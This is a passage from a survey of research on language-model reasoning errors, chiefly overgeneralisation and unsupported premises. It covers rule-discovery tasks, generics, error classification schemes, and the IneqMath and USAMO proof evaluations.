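### Looking for counterexamples

The models in the game study could not gather more evidence. Other researchers have let models choose their own tests, using a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12, which also fitted. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

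The guess is narrower than the true rule, so every triple that fits the guess, such as 8, 10, 12, also fits the rule and cannot expose the mistake. Only a triple that breaks the guess, such as 1, 2, 3, can refute it. When a guess is too broad, as with the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, some of the cases it covers are counterexamples, so testing more of them will eventually reveal one.

A guess that is too narrow also contains an overgeneralisation. Someone who announces that the rule is "even numbers increasing by two" implies that every triple outside that pattern breaks the rule, but may not have tested any of those triples.

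*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used categories of things instead of numbers. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden category was "animals". It then had up to 20 turns to propose other triples or guess the category. A second copy of the same model gave the feedback. GPT-5.2-Chat succeeded in 75% of 100 games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best model not trained to reason. Two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 12% and 21%, less than any of the models without reasoning training.

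Models that tried to refute their own guesses did much better. Among models without reasoning training, 66–82% of tests were cases the model predicted would fit its current guess, compared with 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat. A lower share of these confirming tests predicted success, while feedback errors had no clear effect of their own, so mistaken feedback was not the main reason for failure.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3 models on number rules only, with thinking mode off and on. Thinking raised the success rate from 6% to 21% in the smallest model, from 23% to 34% in the middle one and from 33% to 41% in the largest. But with thinking on, the models proposed only 1.4 to 1.9 triples that conflicted with their guess for every ten that fitted it, compared with 3.5 to 7.2 with thinking off. The gain must therefore have come from something other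 than a greater willingness to challenge their guesses, perhaps from better guesses.

Two prompts that encouraged refutation together raised average success in thinking mode from 42% to 56%. One told the model to build a triple that was the opposite of the last one in some respect. The other asked it to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. The improvement is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that failing to look for counterexamples causes some of the errors.

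### Choosing how far to generalise

Several conclusions of different breadth may fit the same observations. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, built a benchmark to test the choice between them. Occam's razor is the principle that simpler explanations are better, other things being equal. Each question describes a hierarchy of made-up categories and asks for hypotheses that explain some observations. Some questions require induction, and others require abduction, which here means inferring a fact about an individual that would explain its properties.

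In one question, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The expected answer is that dalpists are rainy. A model could instead answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy, which uses three hypotheses where one would do. The benchmark gives this answer credit for "weak" accuracy, which requires only that the hypotheses explain the observations, but not for "strong" accuracy, which requires the simplest set.

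A further score measures how economical an answer is. It is the average number of times each hypothesis helps explain an observation, divided by the same average for the ideal answer. In a worked example, the ideal answer has three hypotheses used nine times in total, an average of three. Another answer has five hypotheses used ten times, an average of two, so it scores 2/3. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained scores zero.

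All seven models in the study exceeded 80% on questions with one hypothesis and one level of categories. On questions with several hypotheses, every model except GPT-4o fell from above 80% to below 50% when a second level was added, even though the average number of hypotheses rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than Llama 3 70B throughout. Their weak accuracy was often nearly perfect on simpler hierarchies, but their strong accuracy was noticeably lower and fell faster as the number of levels grew.

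Most of these failures are not overgeneralisations. The most common error was adding unnecessary hypotheses, such as "every dropant is rainy" alongside "every gomper is rainy" when all dropants are gompers. Models sometimes repeated an observation as its own explanation, which involves no generalisation. Some did overgeneralise by reversing a relationship, for example concluding that all mammals are cats when the answer was that all cats are mammals.

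The benchmark also rewards a generalisation that would often be a fault elsewhere. The expected answer covers all gergits, although Amy, Pamela and Jerry are only three cases and the question mentions no gergit that is rainy. Generalising is correct in this case because Sun and Saparov generated the observations from a general rule. If the same three observations came from a medical record, a careful reader would want more cases.

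A model may answer correctly without weighing the evidence. It might have a fixed tendency to generalise to one level of a hierarchy, such as the category directly above the individuals it has seen. It would then be right when the correct answer was at that level and wrong otherwise. Average accuracy cannot rule this out. A better test would use pairs of questions that differ only in the level of the correct answer, and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

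Bold guesses can also help. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark based on a detective board game, compared models with computer science undergraduates. The models were relatively better at induction when the evidence was incomplete and they could only reach an answer by guessing from several small hints. The same guess would be an overgeneralisation if a model stated it as established in its trace.

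### Statements such as "birds fly"

A model can also overgeneralise by misreading a general statement it was given. "Birds fly" is a generic, a generalisation that allows exceptions, so penguins do not make it false, though they would refute "all birds fly". Someone told that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, and withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such an inference defeasible, and drawing it from a generic is a form of default reasoning.

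Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models on patterns of this kind. Each yes-or-no question gave some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed defeasibly. The researchers took the correct answers from experts' published judgements. Many questions used invented words so that models could not rely on facts about real animals.

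The researchers also tested whether models read generics as exceptionless, by asking whether some conclusions followed deductively. "David has a tail" does not follow deductively from "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", because David might be an exception. The models correctly answered "no" to questions of this form only 25% of the time. When the premise was "all dogs have a tail", so that the conclusion did follow, they were right 75% of the time. Many models therefore seem to treat the two premises alike, though the researchers acknowledge that some may simply tend to answer "yes", or may not distinguish "deductively" from "defeasibly".

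Asking models to explain their reasoning step by step often made them worse at the defeasible questions. The table shows ten of the 18 models that scored above 75% without such a prompt.

| Model | Accuracy without steps (%) | Change with steps (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5 | −7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5 | −12.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 91.4 | −16.3 |
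| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9 | −18.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1 | +3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83.6 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2 | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.1 | −41.5 |

The 18 models dropped by an average of 11.1 points, but three older models (Yi 34B and two versions of Llama 2) account for more than half of the total drop. Without them, the average drop is 5.6 points. Weaker models often improved, and the average drop across all 28 models is 3.9 points. The harm is real for many models, but it is less uniform than the 11.1-point average suggests.

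Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the faulty explanations of three models and found four recurring errors:

- Treating a generic as a universal statement. GPT-4 wrote that "Snerfs are happy" implies that all snerfs are happy.
- Confusing defeasible with deductive reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash considered it likely that Henry the hummingbird drinks nectar, but rejected the inference because it could be false.
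- Relying too much on frequency, for example by rejecting a generic because it might not be true of an overwhelming majority.
- Reasoning sensibly from step to step and then giving an answer that conflicts with the steps.

Only the first of these errors is an overgeneralisation, and it does not always produce a wrong answer. In the snerf example, GPT-4 still gave the expected "no". The other errors mostly make a model too cautious. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that prompting models to reason in steps may cause them to overanalyse an easy question or expose their poor grasp of the concepts, but they did not test these explanations against each other. The study included no models trained to reason at length.

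### Whether reasoning helps

These studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning improves induction. They compared different things.

| Study | Comparison | Task | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Reasoning models and other models | Infer rules from a fixed transcript | Worse on invented rules |
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o with and without a prompt for steps | The same, chess only | Almost none |
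| Kirkpatrick and Sterken | The same models with and without a prompt for steps | Answer yes or no about generics | Worse in 14 of the 18 stronger models |
| Jhaveri and colleagues | The same Qwen3 models with thinking off and on | Find a number rule by testing triples | Better |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Reasoning models and other models | Find a category by testing examples | Usually better, but not in two small models |
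| Sun and Saparov | GPT-5.4 and o3 against Llama 3 70B | Find the simplest hypotheses | Better |

The Qwen3 comparison is the cleanest test of trained reasoning because each model serves as its own control. The game study compared separate models, so size may explain part of the result. For example, its 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 is far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Differences between models also complicate the two most favourable comparisons, since GPT-5.4 is much newer than Llama 3 70B and the strongest players in the category game were not compared with non-reasoning versions of themselves.

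Feedback may also matter, because a model that can test its guess has a chance to recover from a hasty generalisation. In the game study, models could submit only one final rule and were not allowed to express doubt. Without a way to test guesses, long reasoning does not guarantee progress. In *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025), Qwen3-8B often used up its limit of about 32,000 tokens on biology tasks without finishing its reasoning.

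The negative results also come from older models. The newest model in the game study was a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, and the models in the generics study date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-5.2-Chat's success in the category game suggests that later reasoning models are better at induction when they can run tests, but it does not show how they would do with a fixed set of examples.

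## How the errors are classified

Researchers classify faulty steps in different ways, so an unsupported premise in one study may be an assumption, a misreading or a hallucination in another. Some record whether a step's premise or its conclusion is wrong. Others read traces from one kind of task and list the types of error they find. One group started from a theory of human reasoning and tested whether models made the mistakes the theory predicts.

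Most of these schemes have a category for unsupported premises, but many have none for overgeneralisation. The study of hidden rules in games had a class for overgeneralisation, and some schemes for mathematical proofs have labels for reasoning from toy cases and for logical gaps. Of the five schemes below, only one mentions overgeneralisation, as one item in a list of fallacies.

### Wrong premises and wrong conclusions

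In a logic grid puzzle, the solver uses a few clues to match items, such as four dieters with the weight each lost and the diet each followed. Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, gave 274 of these puzzles to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They split the traces into sentences and judged the premise and conclusion of each sentence separately as right or wrong, which gives four classes. A fifth class covers sentences with no conclusion, such as a restated clue.

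They then labelled the cause of each wrong premise. The model might have distorted or made up a clue ("hallucination"), left out information it needed, or relied on an earlier mistake (an accumulation error). A separate class, "assumptions", comes closest to an unsupported premise. It covers premises that the model neither found in the clues nor derived from them, often introduced by words such as "let's assume".

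The match is only partial, because the annotators checked each premise against the puzzle's solution and marked it wrong only if the two conflicted. A guess that happened to be true therefore counted as a correct premise. They judged conclusions the same way. In one trace, GPT-4 had established that Wesley lost 5 pounds and Stuart lost 7, and it concluded that Tom, "being the only person left", lost 9. Raymond was also left, but Tom had lost 9 pounds, so the annotators recorded a wrong premise and a correct conclusion.

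The most common errors were wrong conclusions drawn from correct premises. Hallucinated or assumed premises were also among the ten most common types of error.

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, applied a similar division to 175 multiple-choice questions on American civil procedure, each given with the relevant legal rules. They classified errors in premises as misinterpretations, factual hallucinations or irrelevant material. They classified conclusions by whether the model chose the right option and whether its premises were false or incomplete. A conclusion drawn from incomplete premises is close to a logical gap.

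This scheme splits unsupported premises between two classes. A factual hallucination is an invented fact about the case, which a reader can detect by checking the question. A misinterpretation is a wrong assumption drawn from the text, which may take an expert to detect. In one question, Marla has gone from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plans to leave. The law treats open-ended plans as an intention to stay indefinitely, so her legal home is now in Colorado. Many models answered that it was still Montana because the course would end, which is a misinterpretation because they misapplied the rule without inventing any facts about Marla.

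In 120 traces from four models, human annotators found 115 misinterpretations among 537 premises but only eight factual hallucinations. Twelve of the 120 conclusions rested on incomplete premises.

### Lists of failures

Another approach is to collect the failures that occur in a particular task and name each type. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) did this for fault diagnosis in cloud software. Six open models received the alerts that followed a fault and had to propose three possible causes. The paper lists 16 types of failure. Some are procedural, such as repeating a plan without making progress. Others are specific to fault diagnosis, such as misreading a metric, and the rest could occur in any subject.

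Several of the general types overlap with unsupported premises. "Fabricated evidence" means citing an alert, metric or log entry that is not in the data. "Spurious causal attribution" means claiming without adequate support that one thing caused another, for example by relying on a connection that the system does not have. "Evidential insufficiency" means that the evidence exists but is too weak for the claim.

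Hasty generalisation is classified as an "invalid inference pattern", along with other fallacies such as assuming that an event caused whatever came after it. The study's example is almost the same as the login example and has the same conclusion, that "the whole service is down".

Each failure also receives a severity score. For invalid inferences, a score of 1 means a single minor fallacy with negligible impact. Scores of 3, 4 and 5 mean that fallacies support one, two or all three of the proposed causes. The score depends on how widely fallacies affect the proposed causes, not on how little evidence there was. It also covers every fallacy in the class, so a trace that contains no generalisation can still score 5.

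Riddell and colleagues found that the most common failures on average were a group of four general types: fabricated evidence, weak evidence, spurious causes and mistakes about the order of events. They did not count hasty generalisations separately.

Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, sorted errors by where they arose. A class diagram shows the parts of a piece of software, their attributes and the connections between them. DeepSeek-R1 read a written description of the software, produced a reasoning trace and then wrote code for the diagram. Errors could arise between the description and the trace, within the trace, or between the trace and the code. They call the first and last groups "prompt faithfulness" and "code faithfulness", where "faithfulness" means consistency between texts.

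Unsupported premises mostly fall in the first group, which includes unsupported entities, unsupported relations and over-specific details. For this group, every element in the trace needs an explicit passage in the description to justify it. One description of a film shop includes the sentence "When a movie is not available it is ordered." The trace included a supplier, which the annotators marked as an unsupported entity. In another case, they objected when the model gave each patient of a doctor's surgery a date of birth. Most readers would accept both additions as background knowledge.

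The annotators also recorded "speculative branches", in which the model considers an addition that the description does not support. They counted these even if the model later withdrew the idea, though they rated them as less severe. Some of the counted errors therefore never appeared in the diagram.

In 60 traces from DeepSeek-R1, over-specific details made up 15.0% of all errors and unsupported relations 5.5%. In 20 traces from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the shares were 19.2% and 20.2%. The classification had no class for overgeneralisation.

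### Mistakes predicted from a theory

Suppose a hand of cards contains at least an ace and a queen, or at least a king and a jack. It also contains an ace. Many people conclude that it contains a queen, but this does not follow, because the hand could hold a king, a jack and an ace.

*Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) explains this mistake using the erotetic (question-based) theory of reasoning. According to this theory, people treat the first statement as a question about which of the two situations they are in, then take the ace as the answer and drop the other possibility too early. In a more complicated version with named players, 60% of people made the corresponding mistake.

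Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used software based on this theory to generate 383 problems, each of which should provoke a particular fallacy. They gave the problems to 38 models and asked what, if anything, followed. GPT-4.1 mini translated the answers into formal notation. One program then checked whether each answer followed from the premises, and another checked whether the theory predicted it. Annotators therefore did not have to decide what counts as a fallacy, but the labels still depend on the translation, which the researchers only spot-checked.

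The share of a model's wrong answers that matched a predicted fallacy rose with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers (rank correlation 0.36). But the rating had almost no correlation with the share of correct answers, which averaged 40.6%, and Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between the rating and the proportion of all answers that were fallacies. The cause of the rise is unknown, though stronger models may learn more from human reasoning that contains the same fallacies.

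The order of the premises also affected the models' answers, as it does people's. With the order reversed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly answered half of the problems on which it had committed a predicted fallacy. Some of those corrections might have happened on a second attempt without the reversal, but the effect was statistically significant for most models.

This method labels final answers rather than reasoning steps, and it has no class for unsupported premises or for overgeneralisations. The researchers selected every problem to provoke a fallacy, so the rates also do not indicate how often models commit these fallacies in ordinary use.

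### The login example under three schemes

The table applies three of the schemes to the login example, in a case where the servers actually have separate databases and the service is still running.

| Step | Grid puzzles | Fault diagnosis | Class diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The log shows an error on one server's login page. | No conclusion | No failure | No error |
| 2. All the servers share one database. | Wrong premise (assumption) | Spurious causal attribution | Unsupported relation |
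| 3. So the whole service is down. | Wrong conclusion (wrong reasoning) | Invalid inference pattern | No suitable class |

Step 2 is an unsupported premise in the grid-puzzle scheme, but the annotator would record it only as the premise of step 3, because step 2 draws no conclusion. In the fault-diagnosis scheme, it is closer to a logical gap, because it lacks support for a causal link between the login error and an outage. In the class-diagram scheme, it is a hallucination, as is every error in that scheme. It would probably also be a hallucination in the legal scheme, and step 3 would be a wrong conclusion from a false premise.

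The schemes also differ in whether their labels depend on the facts. If the servers did share a database and the service really had crashed, the grid-puzzle scheme would count both the premise and the conclusion as right, even though the model had no better reason for either. The labels in the other two columns would stay the same. However, the instructions for fault diagnosis allow plausible speculation that fits the known structure of the system, so a lenient judge might accept step 2.

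### How the classes were made and how well annotators agreed

All of these classes, except those in the theory-based scheme, came from reading traces. Tyagi and colleagues read traces in batches of 30 and stopped at 150, when no new types of error appeared. Mishra and colleagues used the same approach on 120. Riddell and colleagues drafted their list from 30 outputs and revised it over seven rounds of 20. Rahmanian and colleagues drafted theirs from 20 traces and then applied it to 40 more. Such a list could easily omit a type of error that is rare in one task or in the models of one year.

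Language models then did much of the labelling.

| Scheme | Labelling by models | Agreement check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | GPT-4o, 1,370 traces | GPT-4o and the researchers, 20 traces | About 86% of steps |
| Legal reasoning | GPT-4o, 875 traces | Three pairs of people, 10 traces | Kappa 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Fault diagnosis | GPT-5, 3,073 traces | Two researchers, 30 traces that GPT-5 had labelled | Kappa 0.92 |
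| Class diagrams | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, checked by GPT-4o, 120 traces | Two people, 40 traces | F1 82% |

These figures use different measures. The grid-puzzle figure is the share of all steps on which GPT-4o and the researchers agreed. Most steps contained no error, so the figure could be high even if the two often disagreed about the faulty ones. The published examples are also not fully consistent. In one, the human annotators marked a restated clue as a right premise with a right conclusion, while in another GPT-4o marked a restated clue as having no conclusion.

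Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, so 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The legal figure comes from only ten traces, all by one small model. The fault-diagnosis figure is the highest, but the researchers reviewed traces that GPT-5 had already labelled, which could have raised their agreement if they saw its labels.

F1 is stricter because it counts a match only when both annotators mark the same error at the same place, and it ignores agreement that a step is sound. F1 was 94% for mismatches between the trace and the code, which implies that both annotators marked 142 of the 160 errors that either of them found. It was 80% for mismatches between the description and the trace (71 of 107), the group that includes most unsupported premises, and 62% for faults within the reasoning (52 of 116). Rahmanian and colleagues also dropped a class for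 circular reasoning because the annotators could not agree on its boundaries.

Annotators agree more easily when they can compare two texts directly than when they have to judge whether a step is reasonable. Identifying overgeneralisation would require the latter kind of judgement, and none of the four studies measured agreement on it.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The percentages in these studies are shares of different things. The 115 misinterpretations in the legal traces are 21% of premises. The 15.0% for over-specific details in class diagrams is a share of errors, as is Ovalle and colleagues' figure for unsupported claims. Richardson and colleagues measured fallacies as a share of wrong answers. Converting any of these figures into another would require further counts, such as the number of errors per trace.

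An error type's share of the total can also change because other types have become more or less common. Errors between the description and the trace made up 30.9% of the total for DeepSeek-R1 and 56.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the published figures imply that their number per trace rose only from about 2.2 to 3.0. Most of the change in share came from a fall in mismatches between the trace and the code, from about 3.4 per trace to 0.3.

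The choice of labeller matters at least as much, and could make the same traces appear mostly sound or mostly faulty. In the legal study, people found errors in 41 of the 135 premises written by Mistral 7B, or 30%. GPT-4o flagged at least 48 of the 135, or 36%. When Mishra and colleagues gave the same instructions to Gemini 1.5 Flash, it caught 78% of the errors but accepted only about a fifth of the sound premises, which implies it flagged nearly 80% of all premises.

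The order of the checks can affect the counts. In the fault-diagnosis study, GPT-5 was instructed to skip the remaining checks on a proposed cause once it found fabricated evidence there. A model that fabricated evidence more often could then appear to rely on weak evidence less often, because GPT-5 would check fewer of that model's proposed causes for that error.

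## How often the two errors occur in mathematical proofs

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed counts of the two faults in mathematics. It introduces IneqMath, a set of inequality problems, and checks the same solutions for both faults. It reports each rate as a share of solutions, so the two rates can be compared.

### The problems and the judges

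An inequality compares two expressions, as in a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for all positive a and b. A program cannot easily check a proof written in ordinary language, so Sheng and colleagues turned each inequality into a question with a short answer. In a bound problem, the task is to find a constant, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) always holds (the answer is 2). In a relation problem, the task is to choose which of ≤, ≥, =, < or > belongs between two expressions, or "none of the above".

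The test set has 96 bound problems and 104 relation problems. Medal-level competitors from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, wrote them for this test so that models would not have seen them in training. The prompt asked for rigorous steps as well as an answer.

Five judges, each a language model with its own instructions, then examine each solution. A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five. The table shows the judges' agreement with human labels as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement.

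| Judge | What it looks for | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | A wrong constant or relation | 1.00 |
| Toy case | A general conclusion drawn from particular values | 0.91 |
| Logical gap | A significant claim or step without justification | 0.96 |
| Approximation | Rounded decimals used in place of exact values | 0.96 |
| Calculation | Mistakes in arithmetic | 0.80 |

A toy-case error is an overgeneralisation. In one relation problem, GPT-4.1 had to compare these two expressions for all positive a, b and c:

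(a + √(ab) + ∛(abc)) / 3 and ∛(a · (a + b)/2 · (a + b + c)/3)

The model first set all three variables to 1, which makes both expressions equal to 1. It then tried a = 1, b = 4 and c = 16, which makes the first about 2.33 and the second about 2.60. After a few more tests with the same outcome, it answered that the first expression is always less than or equal to the second. The answer is correct, but the tests do not prove it. The toy-case judge flags the use of test values only when the general conclusion depends on them, so a model can still try values while exploring a problem, to find where two sides are equal or to refute a claim.

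The gap judge's results combine unsupported premises and logical gaps. In one bound problem, five positive numbers add up to 5, and the task is to find the smallest C for which abc + bcd + cde + dea + eab ≤ C. OpenAI's o4-mini based its solution on the claim that the maximum must occur when all the variables are equal because the expression stays the same when they rotate. Setting them equal gives the correct answer, 5, but symmetry does not guarantee a maximum there. For example, x² + y² is also symmetric, but for non-negative x and y that add up to 2, it equals 2 when x = y and 4 when x = 2 and y = 0.

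The instructions tell the gap judge to ignore toy cases, which should keep it from counting the same fault a second time. They also let a solution use simple algebra and well-known theorems without proving them, but a solution that uses calculus to find a minimum has to show the main steps.

### How reliable the judgements are

Sheng and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on 80 solutions. The toy-case judge matched the human labels on 73 and the gap judge on 77. They used separate judges because a single judge agreed poorly with the human labels when it had to assess the answer and all four types of fault at once.

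Agreement on new solutions may be lower, because the researchers tried up to eight models in some of the roles and chose between them partly by their scores on these same solutions. The choice made a large difference for the gap judge, whose F1 was 0.50 with GPT-4o mini and 0.96 with o4-mini.

The judges sometimes miss an overgeneralisation that looks like a proof. In one solution, a model assumed that three variables were equal and used calculus to find the minimum under that assumption. The toy-case judge passed the solution because the calculus was correct, even though the solution did not cover unequal values.

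None of the judges systematically checks that each algebraic step is valid, and two of the solutions that the study presents as correct contain invalid steps. In one, o4-mini tries to find the minimum of a² + b² + c² + 4abc/3, where a, b and c are the sides of a triangle and add up to 3. It shows that a² + b² + c² is at least 3 and that abc is at most 1, then concludes that the whole expression is at least 3 + 4/3. The answer is correct, but the last step is invalid because an upper bound on abc cannot give a lower bound on the total.

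The other solution, also by o4-mini, relies on an "elementary" inequality that it states for all positive numbers:

(v + w)/√((u + v)(u + w)) < 2u/(2v + w) + 2u/(2w + v)

If u = 1 and v = w = 10, the left side is about 1.82 and the right side about 0.13, so the inequality is false. The study's experts praise both solutions in their comments. A solution that IneqMath counts as fully correct may therefore still be unsound.

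### What IneqMath found

In the study's main results, 85.0% of solutions had logical gaps and 59.7% generalised from toy cases. Models gave the correct answer to 43.0% of problems on average, but only 5.0% of solutions passed all five judges. Grok 3 mini's score dropped the most, from 71.5% when only answers were graded to 6.0% when the steps were graded too.

The study tested 29 models, but these averages cover only the 24 in its main table. Adding the other five, whose scores are on the public IneqMath leaderboard, changes the averages to 86.5% for gaps and 54.3% for toy cases. The toy-case rate falls because four of the five are small models that rarely made that error, though almost all of their solutions had gaps. Llama 3.1 8B passed the toy-case check on 90.5% of problems and the gap check on none. Passing the toy-case check is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning, since a solution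 with hardly any argument can also pass.

OpenAI's o3 is much more capable but shows the same contrast. It rarely treated examples as proof, passing the toy-case check on 93.5% of problems, but it often left out a justification that the argument needed, passing the gap check on only 39.5%.

Both errors were more common in bound problems than in relation problems. Toy-case errors occurred in 65.2% of solutions to bound problems and 54.5% of solutions to relation problems, and gaps occurred in 89.0% and 81.3%, respectively. The difference in toy-case errors might be unexpected, because testing a few values often suggests which symbol to choose in a relation problem, which could encourage this error.

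These rates count solutions with at least one fault, so they do not mean that most steps were faulty. On one task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro got 98% of steps right but only 79% of whole proofs, and GPT-5.2 got 99% of steps and 94% of proofs. If errors were independent, a model that got 98% of steps right would complete only about 67% of twenty-step proofs without a mistake.

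### Model size and token limits

Larger models gave more correct answers, but their solutions were not much sounder. Qwen2.5-72B answered 42.0% of problems correctly, but only 2.5% of its solutions passed every check. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 35.0% and 3.0%.

Sheng and colleagues also conclude that longer reasoning brings limited gains, which level off beyond about 20,000 tokens. However, they limited most models to 10,000 tokens in their main results, which was too few for some. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of problems correctly, below the 8.5% expected from random guessing. With a limit of 30,000 it reached 68.0%, so most of its earlier responses had probably been cut off before the answer.

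The leaderboard has results for several models at two limits. All figures except the limits are percentages of solutions.

| Model | Token limit | Correct answer | No toy-case error | No logical gap | Passed all five judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10,000 | 7.0 | 88.5 | 19.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30,000 | 68.0 | 87.5 | 63.0 | 43.5 |
| o3 | 10,000 | 37.0 | 93.5 | 39.5 | 21.0 |
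| o3 | 40,000 | 72.0 | 96.5 | 56.0 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 10,000 | 36.5 | 94.5 | 47.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-5 | 30,000 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 69.0 | 47.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 10,000 | 12.0 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 40,000 | 73.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 9.5 |
| o1 | 10,000 | 62.5 | 34.5 | 17.5 | 8.0 |
| o1 | 40,000 | 68.0 | 28.5 | 19.0 | 7.5 |

A response that is cut off halfway will usually fail the gap check because its argument is unfinished, but it may pass the toy-case check because it has not yet drawn a conclusion. The cut-offs therefore made some models look more prone to gaps than they were. With a higher length limit, the share of o3's solutions with gaps falls from 60.5% to 44.0%.

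The cut-offs had little effect on the averages. Replacing the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 with their scores at higher token limits changes the average for gaps from 85.0% to 81.5% and the average for toy cases from 59.7% to 59.9%. Other models may also have run out, but most of those in the table had high rates of gaps even when they usually reached an answer.

Raising the token limit helped mainly where the lower one had kept models from finishing. o1 answered most problems within 10,000 tokens, and its solutions were no sounder at 40,000. DeepSeek-R1 gave six times as many correct answers at the higher limit, but fewer than one in ten of its solutions passed every check, mostly because it used rounded decimals.

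Other kinds of help had mixed effects. Giving models the theorems a solution needed raised the share of fully correct solutions by up to 11 percentage points, and a round of self-criticism helped a little. Giving them theorems that were merely common lowered the scores of weaker models. Showing them worked examples usually improved the results by less than two points, according to the IneqMath project page.

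In February 2026, GPT-5 led the leaderboard with a score of 47.0%. Of its solutions, 4.5% generalised from toy cases, but 31.0% had gaps. Correct answers were still a poor guide to sound solutions. Grok 4 had the highest share of correct answers (76.0%) but passed every check on only 8.0% of problems. The leaderboard's newest models date from August 2025, so it does not show how often current models make either error.

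### Human grading of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Human graders found the same faults in solutions to problems that explicitly asked for proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with four attempts at each. The four expert graders had all been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven points, seeing the written solution but not the reasoning trace.

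The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with an average of 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and the other seven models each scored 2.0 or less. Most of the points came from the two easiest problems.

The graders recorded the first serious failure in each solution and classified it as faulty logic, an unproven or false assumption, the wrong overall approach, or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic, which included unjustified leaps, was the most common. Models also often called a crucial step "trivial" without proving it. o3-mini did this frequently, even though the prompt included an instruction not to skip important steps and a warning that models would lose marks for skipping them.

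Models often overgeneralised by finding a pattern in small numerical cases and asserting without proof that it would continue. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead derived a result for one coefficient of a polynomial and extended it to all the others with the words "Continuing this logic". Petrov and colleagues note that relying on patterns can work when a problem needs only a numerical answer. Training that rewards correct answers would therefore do little to discourage this.

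Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes supported a proof with a theorem or publication that the graders could not find, as it did in all four of its attempts at Problem 6. A reader might accept such a premise because it appears to have a source, whereas a step labelled "trivial" clearly lacks a proof.

Petrov and colleagues do not give separate rates for the two faults, and they recorded only the first failure, which would hide any later ones. Their results confirm that the faults occur in proofs that people have checked, but cannot be used to test IneqMath's percentages. In nearly all of the solutions, the model wrote that it had solved the problem, so these claims were little help in finding the faulty ones. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not give a rigorous proof.

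### Proofs by newer models

These scores are now badly out of date. Enterprise DNA (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. The results come from MathArena, an evaluation platform that Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Three models graded the solutions, and people then reviewed them all.

*AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five models on the six problems of the 2026 IMO, giving seven points for a complete argument and zero if any essential step lacked proof. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems in both Anthropic's coding agent and AutoFyn, the agent system the report describes. A different model audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

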